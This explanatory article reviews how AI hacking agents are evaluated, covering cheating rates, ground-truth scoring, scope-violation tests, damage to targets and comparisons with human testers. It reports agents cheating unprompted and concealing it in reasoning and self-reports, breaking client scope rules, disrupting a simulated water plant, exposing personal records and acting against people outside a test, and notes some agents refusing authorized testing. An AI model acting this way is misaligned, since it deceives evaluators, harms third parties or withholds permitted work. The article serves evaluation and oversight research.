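The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that an agent takes to reach its goal by an unintended route. The label does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, all five models attempted to cheat in security tests, unprompted. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with model capability.

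These rates include both successful and failed attempts. They are lower bounds because AISI used an AI monitor that may have missed some cases. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not raised those results. It cannot rule out cases that both the monitor and its reviewers missed.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. They did not consistently disclose what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning also often left it out. The Decoder reports that 87% of Claude Opus 4.7's cheating actions had no accompanying reasoning.

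Other published rates are far lower or far higher. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, found successful cheating in 0.3% of Cybench logs. They found it in 4.8% of logs from a private version of CVE-Bench, where agents caused the required damage without using the specified flaw. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 Cybench puzzles and found signs of cheating in 37.1% of the successes.

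Much of the disagreement disappears once the definitions are side by side:

| Test | What the rate counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, US government logs | Successes due to cheating | All logs | at least 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench, US government logs | Successes due to cheating | All logs | at least 4.8% |
| UK government security tasks | Attempts to cheat, successful or not | All runs of each model | at least 7.8% to 14.1% |
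| CTF-ABACUS, four benchmarks | Flags with no exploit or confirmed reasoning | Recovered flags | 16.2% |
| Cybench, web search and no stated rule | Successes with any sign of cheating | Successes | 37.1% |
| Cybench, web search and a severe warning | Successes with any sign of cheating | Successes | 5.9% |

The 37.1% comes from conditions that made shortcuts easy. Agents had a web search tool, and in that part of the study nobody had told them not to look for solutions, so "cheating" is a harsh word. The study also counts a success as cheated if the agent searched for the puzzle by name, even if the search didn't help. The figure is best understood as the share of successes that are doubtful when an evaluator offers web access, uses old puzzles and doesn't forbid looking up solutions. Some published tests may well have used such conditions.

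A plain instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately reduced the share of doubtful successes to 14.7%, and a severe warning reduced it to 5.9%. Eight of the 22 models still had at least one doubtful success after the severe warning. Such instructions are easy to add and clearly worthwhile, but they can't replace isolation.

Isolation has also become more urgent for safety reasons. AISI paused its riskiest security tests after agents used their internet access to act against people outside a test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most testing around 1 October, with tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring.

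### When checking reverses a ranking

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 puzzles. Agent A recovers 80 flags and agent B recovers 70, so A appears to be better. A reviewer then reads the traces and finds a demonstrated exploit behind 65% of A's flags and 85% of B's. That leaves A with 52 verified successes (80 × 0.65) and B with about 60 (70 × 0.85 = 59.5), which puts B ahead.

The reviewer may have made mistakes. At the error rates from Milner and colleagues' human check, the corrected totals would be about 52 for A and 57 for B, so B would still lead, but by less. A bigger uncertainty is what A could have done without the shortcuts. An unverified flag doesn't show that A was unable to solve the puzzle properly. If A could have solved 8 of its 28 unverified puzzles properly, it would match B's verified total.

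In tests by Kouremetis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each solved 19 of 23 puzzles when no rule forbade cheating. Only 8 of Opus 4.8's successes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's, so counting only clean successes makes GPT-5.5 look far better. But after a simple instruction to solve the puzzles legitimately, Opus 4.8 solved 20 and GPT-5.5 solved 17, all of them cleanly. The researchers estimate that a difference of up to four puzzles can arise by chance, so this is roughly a tie. Opus 4.8 had evidently often cheated on puzzles it could have solved legitimately. Rerunning the test with clear rules measured its ability much better than discarding the doubtful successes did.

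How evaluators score cheating can affect a result more than anything else. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the task length, in human working time, at which the model fails half the time. According to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure.

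How an agent succeeds matters because, as Kirgis and colleagues argue, a test is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. In security, whether a shortcut should count depends on whether it would also work on a client's network. An agent that notices a password in plain view on such a network has found a real weakness, but looking up a puzzle's solution teaches it nothing it could use there, because nobody has published a guide to the client's network.

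### What to ask for when the traces are private

Traces can be as sensitive as the unrepaired flaws and test tasks that vendors keep private. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and letting independent evaluators read the rest under controlled access. CAISI suggests publishing the traces for a representative subset of tasks. If the vendor picks the subset, readers need to know how, because a few impressive traces are weak evidence about the others.

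If no traces are available, the most useful figures to request are how many flags the agent recovered and how many of those successes a review confirmed. The vendor should also explain how it handled the rest, because counting a doubtful run as a failure, leaving it out of the total, and running it again under clearer rules can produce three different scores.

A reader also needs to know whether the agent had internet access, whether solutions were online at the time, what the instructions prohibited, and who reviewed the results. "We checked for cheating" could mean that people read every successful trace, that an AI judge scanned them, or that someone asked the agent whether it had cheated. If an AI judge reviewed the traces, the vendor should report how often people agreed with it and on how many cases.

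These are modest requests. CAISI, AISI and other evaluators have published a joint guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), and CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* points to free software for this work. Four developers in the study by Kouremetis and colleagues evaluate hacking ability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI). Yet the study found that none of their technical reports described auditing the hacking results for cheating. Anthropic had audited its software engineering tests of Claude Opus 4.7, but not the security tests in the same report.

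A reader who gets no answers can't correct the score by subtracting a standard percentage. In Milner and colleagues' study, 8.6% of flags on one benchmark and 31.0% on another had neither an exploit nor confirmed reasoning behind them, even though the models and scaffold were the same.

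## Counting vulnerabilities when the full list is unknown

An agent testing a client's network produces a list of suspected flaws rather than recovering a flag. Someone then has to work out which flaws are real, which are duplicates, and how many the agent missed. Counting the misses is hardest because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a realistic system.

*From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for scoring such reports. Five of the six authors work for Ethiack, a Portuguese company that sells a testing agent called Hackian, and the sixth is at the University of Notre Dame. Ethiack calls the protocol EthiBench.

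### How the protocol works

The evaluators first write the ground truth for each target, naming and describing every flaw they know about. An entry that reads only "poor access control" will match almost any report on that subject, but if the entry specifies how to reach the flaw, an agent that reached it another way will wrongly lose credit.

Conde and colleagues listed 108 flaws in three open-source web applications. Sixty are in vuln-bank, a deliberately insecure banking site, 28 are in a similar practice application called PayGoat, and 20 are in one of XBOW's 104 puzzles. Security researchers started from flaws the applications' makers had disclosed and added to the list as they ran experiments. According to Ethiack's *AI Pentesting Benchmarks Are So Bad, We Made a New One*, flag scoring would miss 18 of the 20 flaws in the XBOW puzzle.

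An AI judge then compares each report with each entry and decides whether they describe the same flaw. It may match one report to several entries, or several reports to one entry, because reports and entries are often vague.

Software turns these loose matches into one-to-one pairs, choosing the combination that gives the agent the most credit. Suppose report A could describe flaw 1 or flaw 2, and report B could describe only flaw 1. Pairing A with flaw 1 would leave B unmatched, so the software pairs A with flaw 2 and B with flaw 1. If both reports could describe only flaw 1, the agent gets credit for one and the other counts as a duplicate, so reporting the same flaw repeatedly doesn't earn more credit.

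To check the judge, security researchers sorted 50 reports by hand into 25 real flaws and 25 false alarms. GPT-5.4 Mini, the model they chose as judge, got about one wrong on average. This is encouraging but may overstate the model's accuracy, because they chose it for doing well on these same 50 reports. The check is also weak evidence of how well the system handles true duplicates, because the 25 real reports all described different flaws.

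Experts periodically review the reports that didn't match any flaw on the list of known flaws. If a report describes a real flaw that the list lacked, they add the flaw, and the agents' scores are recalculated automatically. Conde and colleagues expect to need fewer of these reviews as the list matures.

### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of an agent's reports that are correct, and recall is the share of the listed flaws that the agent found. An agent could get perfect precision by reporting a single obvious flaw, or high recall by reporting everything it suspects. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

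F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that reports one of 20 flaws and nothing else has 100% precision and 5% recall. The ordinary average of the two is 52.5%, but the F1 score is under 10%.

Suppose an agent submits 24 reports on a target with 20 known flaws, and 12 of the reports match 12 different flaws. Its precision is 12 ÷ 24, or 50%. Its recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, and its F1 is 55%. Experts then read the 12 unmatched reports and confirm that 4 describe real flaws missing from the list. The same 24 reports now include 16 correct ones, and the list has grown to 24 flaws, so precision, recall and F1 all rise to 67%.

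The same review can lower another agent's score. A second agent that found 12 of the original 20 flaws, but none of the 4 new ones, would drop from 60% recall to 50%. The lower score is fair if the experts also reviewed the second agent's unmatched reports. If they reviewed only the first agent's, the list would be biased towards the kinds of flaws that agent is good at finding.

One way to treat agents alike is to audit a sample of each agent's reports. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents find defects in apps, includes an audit of 20 unmatched reports from every agent. Such a small sample gives only a rough estimate, but it keeps the audit manageable.

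Leaving the review to an AI model would be even cheaper but riskier. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), the best AI filter for false alarms wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. It was reliable on common injection flaws, where an attacker's input runs as code or a command, but much worse on flaws that require wider knowledge to recognize, such as weak encryption.

Ethiack's version of precision also fails to count duplicates, because it divides correct reports by correct reports plus false alarms. If 4 of the 12 unmatched reports in the example had been duplicates instead, precision would have been 12 ÷ 20, or 60%, although the client would still have had 24 reports to read.

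### Results for Claude Code, PentAGI and Strix

Conde and colleagues tested PentAGI and Strix, two open-source testing agents, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. PentAGI and Strix each ran with four language models, while Claude Code ran only with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every agent received a web address and an instruction to find and exploit all the vulnerabilities there. Each combination of agent and model made three fresh runs on each target.

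The paper gives Claude Code's precision as 81.24% and lists the gaps between the four set-ups with the highest F1. Because F1 depends only on precision and recall, these numbers are enough to work out the other scores approximately:

| Set-up | Precision | Recall | F1 | Flaws found per run, of 108 | False alarms per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 81% | 45% | 58% | 49 | 11 |
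| PentAGI, Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 44% | 54% | 47 | 20 |
| PentAGI, GPT-5.4 | 82% | 30% | 44% | 32 | 7 |
| Strix, Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | 26% | 41% | 28 | 1 |

None of the agents found half of the known flaws in an average run. Claude Code had the highest F1 score and was the most efficient in cost and time, though it produced fairly many duplicates. PentAGI cost more, took longer and raised the most false alarms. Agents running on the open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen generally produced fewer reports and missed more flaws.

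The best choice depends on how many reports a customer can check. A company with three applications like these might accept 11 false alarms to find 49 flaws. A company with 300 would face about 1,100 false alarms from Claude Code and far fewer from Strix, but Strix would miss roughly 2,000 flaws that Claude Code would find. Conde and colleagues suggest that such a customer could set a minimum precision and choose among the systems that meet it, which would favour Strix with Sonnet.

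They don't present the results as a definitive ranking, partly because users can configure all three systems in many ways. The applications are also public, so the models may have learned about some of the flaws in training.

### Pooling several runs

An agent may explore a different part of the target on each run, so Conde and colleagues also merged the reports from all three runs and scored them together. With Sonnet, merging the reports nearly doubled Strix's recall, and Strix stayed precise. PentAGI with the same model lost a lot of precision, and on two of the three targets its F1 fell below its single-run average.

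Ethiack's *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World Part 2* reports that 75% of PentAGI's correct findings on the XBOW puzzle appeared in all three runs, while Strix's runs overlapped much less. A customer who plans to test repeatedly might therefore prefer Strix, even though it has the lowest single-run F1 in the table.

Part of PentAGI's decline may come from how the protocol counts reports. According to Ethiack's *From Controlled to the Wild*, the guide to the released code, the software combines the runs without first removing repeats. It counts each real flaw once and sets aside further correct reports of it as duplicates, but a false alarm that recurs in all three runs seems to count three times. An agent that submitted the same 10 correct and 2 false reports in each run would be scored as having 10 correct reports and 6 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 83% to 63%,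 although a client would need to dismiss each false alarm only once.

### Where Ethiack's own agent ranks

Conde and colleagues left Hackian out of the paper, but Conde (2026) added it to the comparison in July 2026 in *Evaluating Pentesting Agents for the Real-World*. In the second post in the series, Hackian scored 12.28 percentage points higher than Claude Code on F1, 12.35 higher on recall and 9.56 higher on precision, with the same underlying model. Those gaps imply that Hackian had a precision of about 91%, a recall of 57% and an F1 of 70%, the highest F1 of any system tested.

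Ethiack concedes that readers should distrust claims like "our agent wins on our benchmark." It responds that the protocol, targets and ground truth are public, so anyone can run the test. The release includes the scoring code, all 108 entries, the exact versions of the targets and a description of the changes Ethiack made to vuln-bank to remove hints that the site is insecure on purpose. Another team can rerun Claude Code, PentAGI and Strix, dispute an entry or try a different judge. But to check Hackian's score, the team would also need access to Hackian or its reports.

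Hackian may also have had an advantage that publishing the materials can't remove. Ethiack developed the protocol because other benchmarks were a poor guide to improving its agent, and Conde writes that F1 is usually the company's main measure for decisions. Its developers have therefore probably tuned Hackian for this scoring, and perhaps for these targets. Ethiack's researchers also extended the ground truth through experiments. If some of the additions came from Hackian's reports, the list would favour Hackian, as in the worked example. The 12-point lead is large enough that it may still be real, but a test by an outside team on new targets would provide much better evidence.

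Ethiack's later post, *Strategy is Key*, reports that Hackian with Claude Opus 5 reached an F1 of about 80% per run and 90% over three pooled runs. Ethiack scored these runs against an updated ground truth that it had not yet published, so outsiders could not check the results at the time. These scores are also not comparable with the earlier 70%, because changing the ground truth can change the score by itself.

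### Why the number of reports can mislead

A vendor's advertised count of the vulnerabilities its agent has reported may include some that other people had already found. For example, programme owners marked 208 of XBOW's HackerOne reports as duplicates. The problem has grown as more people use similar tools. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the creator of Linux as saying that AI reports had made the project's security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools.

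Those reports may have been correct. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Willy Tarreau, who said the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and now received five to ten a day. He said most were now correct, but duplicates, which had never happened before, were arriving daily, so even an accurate report could give the maintainers nothing new to fix.

Some reports describe flaws that developers have already fixed. Torvalds said people on the list spent much of their time pointing this out. These reports can be hard to detect. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) warns that developers fix many flaws without publishing a report, so if a language model presents one of those flaws as a new discovery, there may be no public record to disprove the claim.

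Even a count of distinct, confirmed flaws may consist mostly of easy ones. *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools*, from the security testing company NetSPI, describes a benchmark of 184 known flaws in five web applications. NetSPI staff have rated 173 of the flaws for difficulty, including 117 as easy and 16 as hard. An agent that found only the easy flaws, but all of them, would find 68% of the rated flaws. That is higher than the 57.9% that NetSPI's newly trained testers average on the full benchmark, but it wouldn't make the agent a better tester. NetSPI therefore plans to score easy, moderate and hard flaws separately.

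### What severity labels add

Severity labels help to distinguish an agent that finds serious flaws from one that finds many trivial ones. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 using factors such as how easy it is to exploit and how much harm it could do. Conde and colleagues convert the rating of each flaw an agent finds into points and add them up:

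| CVSS rating | Points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 3.9 | 3 |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | 15 |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | 30 |
| 9.0 to 10 | 50 |

An agent would need to find 17 flaws in the lowest scoring band to outscore a single flaw in the highest. Points rise sharply between bands, so raising a flaw's rating from 8.9 to 9.0 adds 20 points.

People often disagree by more than that tenth of a point. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 users of the scale. In a follow-up, 59 participants rated flaws from the main survey again, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. Official sources also disagree, and sometimes each rating is defensible. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers could exploit in two ways, one much harder than the other, so its rating depends on which way the rater considers.

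The protocol reduces this problem by attaching severity ratings to the ground truth, so two agents get the same points for the same flaw. Letting each vendor rate its own agent's findings would be much worse. Severity points still need to appear beside precision, because false alarms don't lower the total. PentAGI had both the highest severity score and the most false alarms.

### Scoring harm to the target

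An agent could find every flaw and still take the client's website offline. Ethiack's protocol does not measure such disruption, although Ethiack suggests that assessing safety may matter more than assessing performance. *PentestJudge* (2025), which describes a way to grade an agent's conduct against a checklist, treats staying within scope and avoiding disruption as requirements for any security test.

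*ScopeBench*, by Caldwell, Harley and colleagues at Dreadnode (2026), measured whether agents respect the limits a client sets. Dreadnode also produced the cheating study by Kouremetis and colleagues. In each of the 30 tasks, the agent can reach the flag only by breaking a stated rule, so capturing the flag proves a violation. An agent can also break a rule without submitting the flag, so an AI judge reads the traces of the other runs. Across 1,440 runs by eight models, captured flags proved 227 violations and the judge found another 331.

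A model's hacking ability did not reliably predict whether it would follow the rules. Without limits, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 71%. With limits, Opus stayed within them in 70% of runs and Sonnet in only 34%. Trinity Large Thinking stayed within them most often, in 87% of runs, but it succeeded in only 12% of runs without limits, so it may sometimes have stayed in scope because it was unable to do otherwise.

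These adherence rates are probably lower than the models would achieve on a normal job. An expert checked 50 of the runs the judge had flagged and found real violations in only 36. The tasks also offered no permitted way to succeed, while a real client's system usually would.

*Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a Stanford student project by Ho, scored damage to the target as well as findings. Four models each had 30 minutes to test a business website and a simulated water-treatment plant. Every 20 seconds, a program checked whether the target still worked properly, including whether the plant's chemical levels were safe. Availability is the share of these checks that the target passed.

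| Model and target | Known flaws found | Availability | Other recorded harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku, water plant | 8 of 10 | 17% | One unsafe change to the plant |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, water plant | 2 of 10 | 100% | None |
| Claude Haiku, website | 7 of 11 | 65% | 4,659 exposures of personal records |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini, website | 8 of 11 | 100% | 21,619 exposures of personal records |

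Claude Haiku found far more flaws than the other models at the water plant, but the plant failed most of its checks during the test. On the website, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini kept the service running but exposed far more personal records, although that count includes repeated views of the same record. The other two models, from Google and Qwen, caused none of these harms but found at most one flaw on each target. Each model tested each target only once, so the differences between models are tentative.

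Ho also combines harms such as exposed records and unsafe changes into a risk-management score, where 1 is best. This score is hard to interpret. The three models that made no unsafe changes at the water plant received 0.69, while Claude Haiku, which made one, received 0.61. A client would learn more from the availability figure and a list of what the agent changed or exposed.

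## Comparing an agent with people, tools and other agents

A result such as 49 flaws found or 12 puzzles solved means little until something else has attempted the same targets under the same conditions. That something else is the baseline, and each kind of baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Skilled people | Could the agent do some of a tester's work? |
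| A conventional vulnerability scanner | Does the agent find anything that a cheaper tool would miss? |
| Other agents | Which agent should a customer choose? |
| The same model in a plain scaffold | What does the vendor's own software add? |
| The previous model in the same scaffold | What does the new model add? |

A vendor whose agent beats five professionals has not shown that it beats the bought-in model it runs on.

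Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, varied the model and the scaffold separately. They ran four agents, each with three Claude models, on 17 new puzzles written for a 24-hour university competition:

| Puzzles solved, out of 17 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 3 | 10 | 12 |
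| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU research agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench research agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The proprietary agent solved nine more puzzles with Sonnet 4.5 than with Haiku 3.5. Its scaffold added only one over the general-purpose Claude Code, which could easily be luck. If its developers had compared it only with the Cybench agent, they could have advertised four times as many solutions. Tang and colleagues attribute the research agents' poor results to restrictive tools, such as a connection tool that could not hold an interactive session.

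### The ARTEMIS study

The most detailed comparison with professionals is the ARTEMIS study, which Lin and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026. Ten professionals, six existing agents and two configurations of ARTEMIS tested a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. All participants worked from the same kind of virtual machine, and the professionals had student-level accounts.

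The professionals described their own qualifications in a questionnaire, and four reported having found critical flaws in applications with at least 500,000 users. The researchers asked each of them to work for at least ten hours over four days of access. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted.

Each valid finding earned points for technical complexity, under the formula described earlier, plus points for severity: 8 if critical, 5 if high, 3 if medium, 2 if low and 1 if informational. These are the main results, in order of score:

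| Participant | Valid reports | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second professional | 8 of 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| Third professional | 13 of 13 | 100% | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
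| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The other three existing agents found nothing. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still surveying the network.

The agents' clearest weakness was false alarms. Of the professionals' 71 reports, 69 (97%) were valid, compared with 15 of 22 (68%) from the two ARTEMIS trials combined. ARTEMIS once reported a successful login after the server had sent it back to the login page, a mistake that a person looking at the screen would be unlikely to make.

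ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical flaw in a remote-control tool that runs in a web browser. ARTEMIS examined the same tool, reported minor configuration problems and moved on. Working from the command line helped it elsewhere. Modern browsers would not load the login page of an old server, so none of the professionals got in, but both ARTEMIS configurations did.

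Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 configuration hints about four flaws it had missed. It had one attempt at each flaw at each of five hint levels. It found every flaw at least once, but only 8 of the 20 attempts succeeded. They conclude that ARTEMIS is limited more by failing to recognise flaws than by failing to exploit them. The results were erratic, though. The paper's results table shows that ARTEMIS found the remote-control flaw when it knew only which machine to examine, but missed it with the most detailed hint.

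### How secure is second place?

ARTEMIS finished 5.2 points ahead of the next professional, less than a single critical flaw's severity points. That professional had noticed an exposed directory server but never returned to it. Another participant earned 10 points for reporting such a server, so the professional could have pushed ARTEMIS into third place by following up.

The scoring formula affects the ranking even more. When a participant only confirms a flaw, the formula gives no points for exploit difficulty and deducts a fifth of those points as a penalty. The professional in fourth place had confirmed 13 flaws but exploited only a few. The paper's appendix lists the difficulty of every finding, so readers can recalculate the ranking. If confirmed flaws earned full credit, that professional would come first with 153 points and ARTEMIS third with 112. Giving confirmed flaws even 5% of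 the exploit points would put the professional ahead of ARTEMIS. ARTEMIS comes second when scored on severity alone and third when scored on complexity alone. None of these weightings puts it below third, so "in the top three" is a much safer claim than "second".

The sample is also small, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Even if the ten were a random sample of penetration testers, beating nine of them would be statistically compatible with an agent that beats only about 55% of the profession. The nine wins also come from the better of two trials.

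The researchers also built ARTEMIS, which raises a separate concern. In an appendix, they compare ARTEMIS with the third-place professional and say they used that comparison to design a second version of the scaffold. They do not say which trials used the second version. If the higher-scoring trial did, ARTEMIS benefited from what they learned from a competitor on the same network. The appendix also lists five reports from a further ARTEMIS run that the ranking leaves out.

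Some of the researchers also have a commercial interest. *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* (Jones, 2025) presents the study on the website of Jones's employer, the AI security company Gray Swan, and ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. OpenAI supported the work with an unrestricted gift, though its Codex agent did poorly.

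Other features of the study may have hurt ARTEMIS or had no clear effect. The professional in first place had done a good deal of reconnaissance before receiving a virtual machine. The ten-hour limit was short compared with most penetration tests, which last one to two weeks. More time might have let the professionals dig deeper, but Jones reports that only ARTEMIS was still submitting flaws after eight and a half hours. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so neither people nor agents had to get past an active defence. The study used a single network, made up mostly of Unix machines, so it is unclear how the ranking would change in a company that runs on Windows.

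The study also didn't include a vulnerability scanner as a competitor. Lin and colleagues rated how hard each flaw was to detect, with a rating of 2 meaning that a scanner can detect it. By that rating, a scanner could have detected 4 of the 9 valid findings in the better ARTEMIS trial and 29 of the professionals' 69. The university already ran a commercial scanner every month, so some of these flaws may have been known but not fixed. Including that scanner's report in the ranking would have shown how much the people and agents found beyond it.

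### Competitions between people and AI teams

Competitions offer far larger human samples than ten people. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, from the training company Hack The Box, analyses NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest of 36 challenges that the company ran in November 2025. Of the teams that attempted at least one challenge, 958 were human and 120 used AI agents. The paper compares the two groups mainly by the share of challenges they solved.

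Hack The Box's headline result is that AI teams had 3.2 times the solve rate of human teams. It divided the AI solve rate by the human rate for each of the 36 challenges, then averaged the ratios. A hard challenge that 1% of human teams and 8% of AI teams solved would therefore add a ratio of 8 to the average, however few teams solved it. More than half of the human teams also solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% and human teams 16%, a ratio of only 1.7. Among the top 5% of teams, the averaged ratio was 1.69. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32.

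Sources disagree on whether the AI teams were faster than the human teams overall. Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Both report that the best AI teams were several times faster than the best human teams.

Hack The Box describes the AI teams in NeuroGrid as having people "in the loop", so the event did not compare people with unaided agents. In *Neurogrid CTF*, one entrant, 0ca (2025), reports finishing fifth with 38 of 45 flags. He solved nothing by hand, but he watched for agents that had stopped and prompted them to try another approach. This supervision was light, but it was more than Codex received in the ARTEMIS study, where it stopped early.

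An agent's rank in a competition depends heavily on who else entered. Tang and colleagues ran their agents alongside a campus competition in which easy, medium and hard puzzles were worth 300, 500 and 1,000 points, and gave them up to three attempts at each puzzle. The proprietary agent with Sonnet 4.5 scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, for about $95 in model fees. But of the 41 players who joined the study, 34 were undergraduates and 17 had never entered such a contest before. 유 (2026) reported in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that the first AI entrant in the final of Codegate, a major South Korean contest, came 18th in the general division. That may well be the greater achievement, because the field was stronger.

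A purely human baseline is also becoming harder to find. In Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. A vendor who reports beating "human teams" in a recent contest therefore needs to say whether those teams used AI. The figure doesn't show that agents caused the high rankings, since strong teams may adopt new tools sooner.

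### What human help adds

Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues (2025), in *AutoPenBench*, measured the effect of human help by running OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 33 tasks. In one version the agent worked alone. In the other, a person divided the job into smaller steps and chose each new step after reading the agent's report on the last.

| Tasks | Agent alone | With human help |
|---|---|---|
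| 22 training exercises | 27% | 59% |
| 11 known flaws in real software | 9% | 73% |
| All 33 | 21% | 64% |

These results are old, so the 21% is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The tripling also overstates how much human help would improve results on a client's network, because the person guiding the agent already knew where the flaws were. Some of the gain may have come from clearing the assisted agent's working memory after each step, rather than from human judgement. Gioacchini and colleagues think this helped the agent stay focused. A fairer baseline would be an autonomous agent that clears its memory just as often.

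Later work found a smaller gain with a stronger agent. Tang and colleagues asked the proprietary agent's developers to retry the five puzzles it had failed, with people watching and stepping in. The agent solved two more, which raised its score from 4,900 to 5,700 and would have put it first. On one of these puzzles, a person told the agent to stop trying to run a program and read its code instead. The person also supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, which amounted to repairing the test environment. Since the developers retried only failures, the score could not fall, and nobody checked how many of the five the agent would have solved alone with another attempt.

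People can also use AI badly. Players in the same competition had an assistant that could use the same Claude models, yet most teams scored below the best autonomous agents. The least experienced players often gave the assistant a whole puzzle repeatedly, hoping for a better answer. This worked 13% of the time, while novices' overall success rate was 27%. A vendor that reports results "with human guidance" should therefore say who gave the guidance, what they knew about the target and how long they spent.

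### Unfair comparisons

An agent can do more work than a person in the same ten hours by running several helper agents at once. ARTEMIS had nearly three working at once on average, and at times eight, so its ten hours contained about 28 hours of agent work. That is an advantage for a customer in a hurry, but it doesn't show that the agent works more skilfully. Extra attempts, such as the three that Tang and colleagues allowed per puzzle, have a similar effect.

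An agent without a usable browser will do badly on websites, whichever model it uses. The NYU agent solved neither of the two web puzzles in the university competition, while the proprietary agent solved both using the same model.

An agent can win a comparison because its rival was weak or badly configured. Three of the six existing agents in the ARTEMIS study scored zero because they refused or stalled. That matters to someone who wants to run them as they come, but it is not evidence that ARTEMIS is better at finding flaws, since Lin and colleagues saw no refusals from the same models inside ARTEMIS. Incalmo and MAPTA also could not accept the full instructions that the other agents received. When a vendor reports beating a rival, readers should check whether the rival ran to the end and whether someone who knows it well set it up. Ethiack's comparison has the related problem that its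 developers knew their own agent far better than the others.

A human comparison group can lack specialists in the skill being tested. The ten professionals in the ARTEMIS study rated their web hacking skill from 4 to 9 out of 10 and their cryptography skill from 3 to 6. They were a sensible choice for testing on a university network. But if a vendor's agent beat the same ten people at cryptography puzzles, the vendor could truthfully say it had beaten experienced professionals, even though none of them was a cryptographer. A small panel also makes the result depend on individuals, as it did when XBOW's agent tied with the best of five testers.

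### Cost per valid finding

ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour in model fees with GPT-5 and $59 with the mixture of models. Lin and colleagues compare this with about $60 an hour for a professional, based on an average US salary of $125,034. The $59 version beat nine of the ten people but cost about as much as a professional, and the $18 version beat only five. Neither version matches Jones's summary that agents can outperform most professionals "at a fraction of the cost".

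Hourly cost also ignores what the hours produce. A customer needs the cost per valid finding, including the time that staff spend on the agent:

cost per valid finding = (running cost + hours of checking and supervision × hourly wage) ÷ valid findings

Suppose that checking a report takes an hour, whether or not it proves valid, and that staff time costs $60 an hour. Suppose also that ARTEMIS spent money evenly during its run, so that the ten hours that counted cost $182 or $590. The researchers kept someone watching the agents throughout, so the last column adds ten hours of that person's time:

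| | Valid reports | Running cost only | With checking | With checking and a supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $30 | $140 | $240 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | $66 | $139 | $206 |
| Ten professionals | 69 of 71 | $87 | $149 | $149, with no supervisor |

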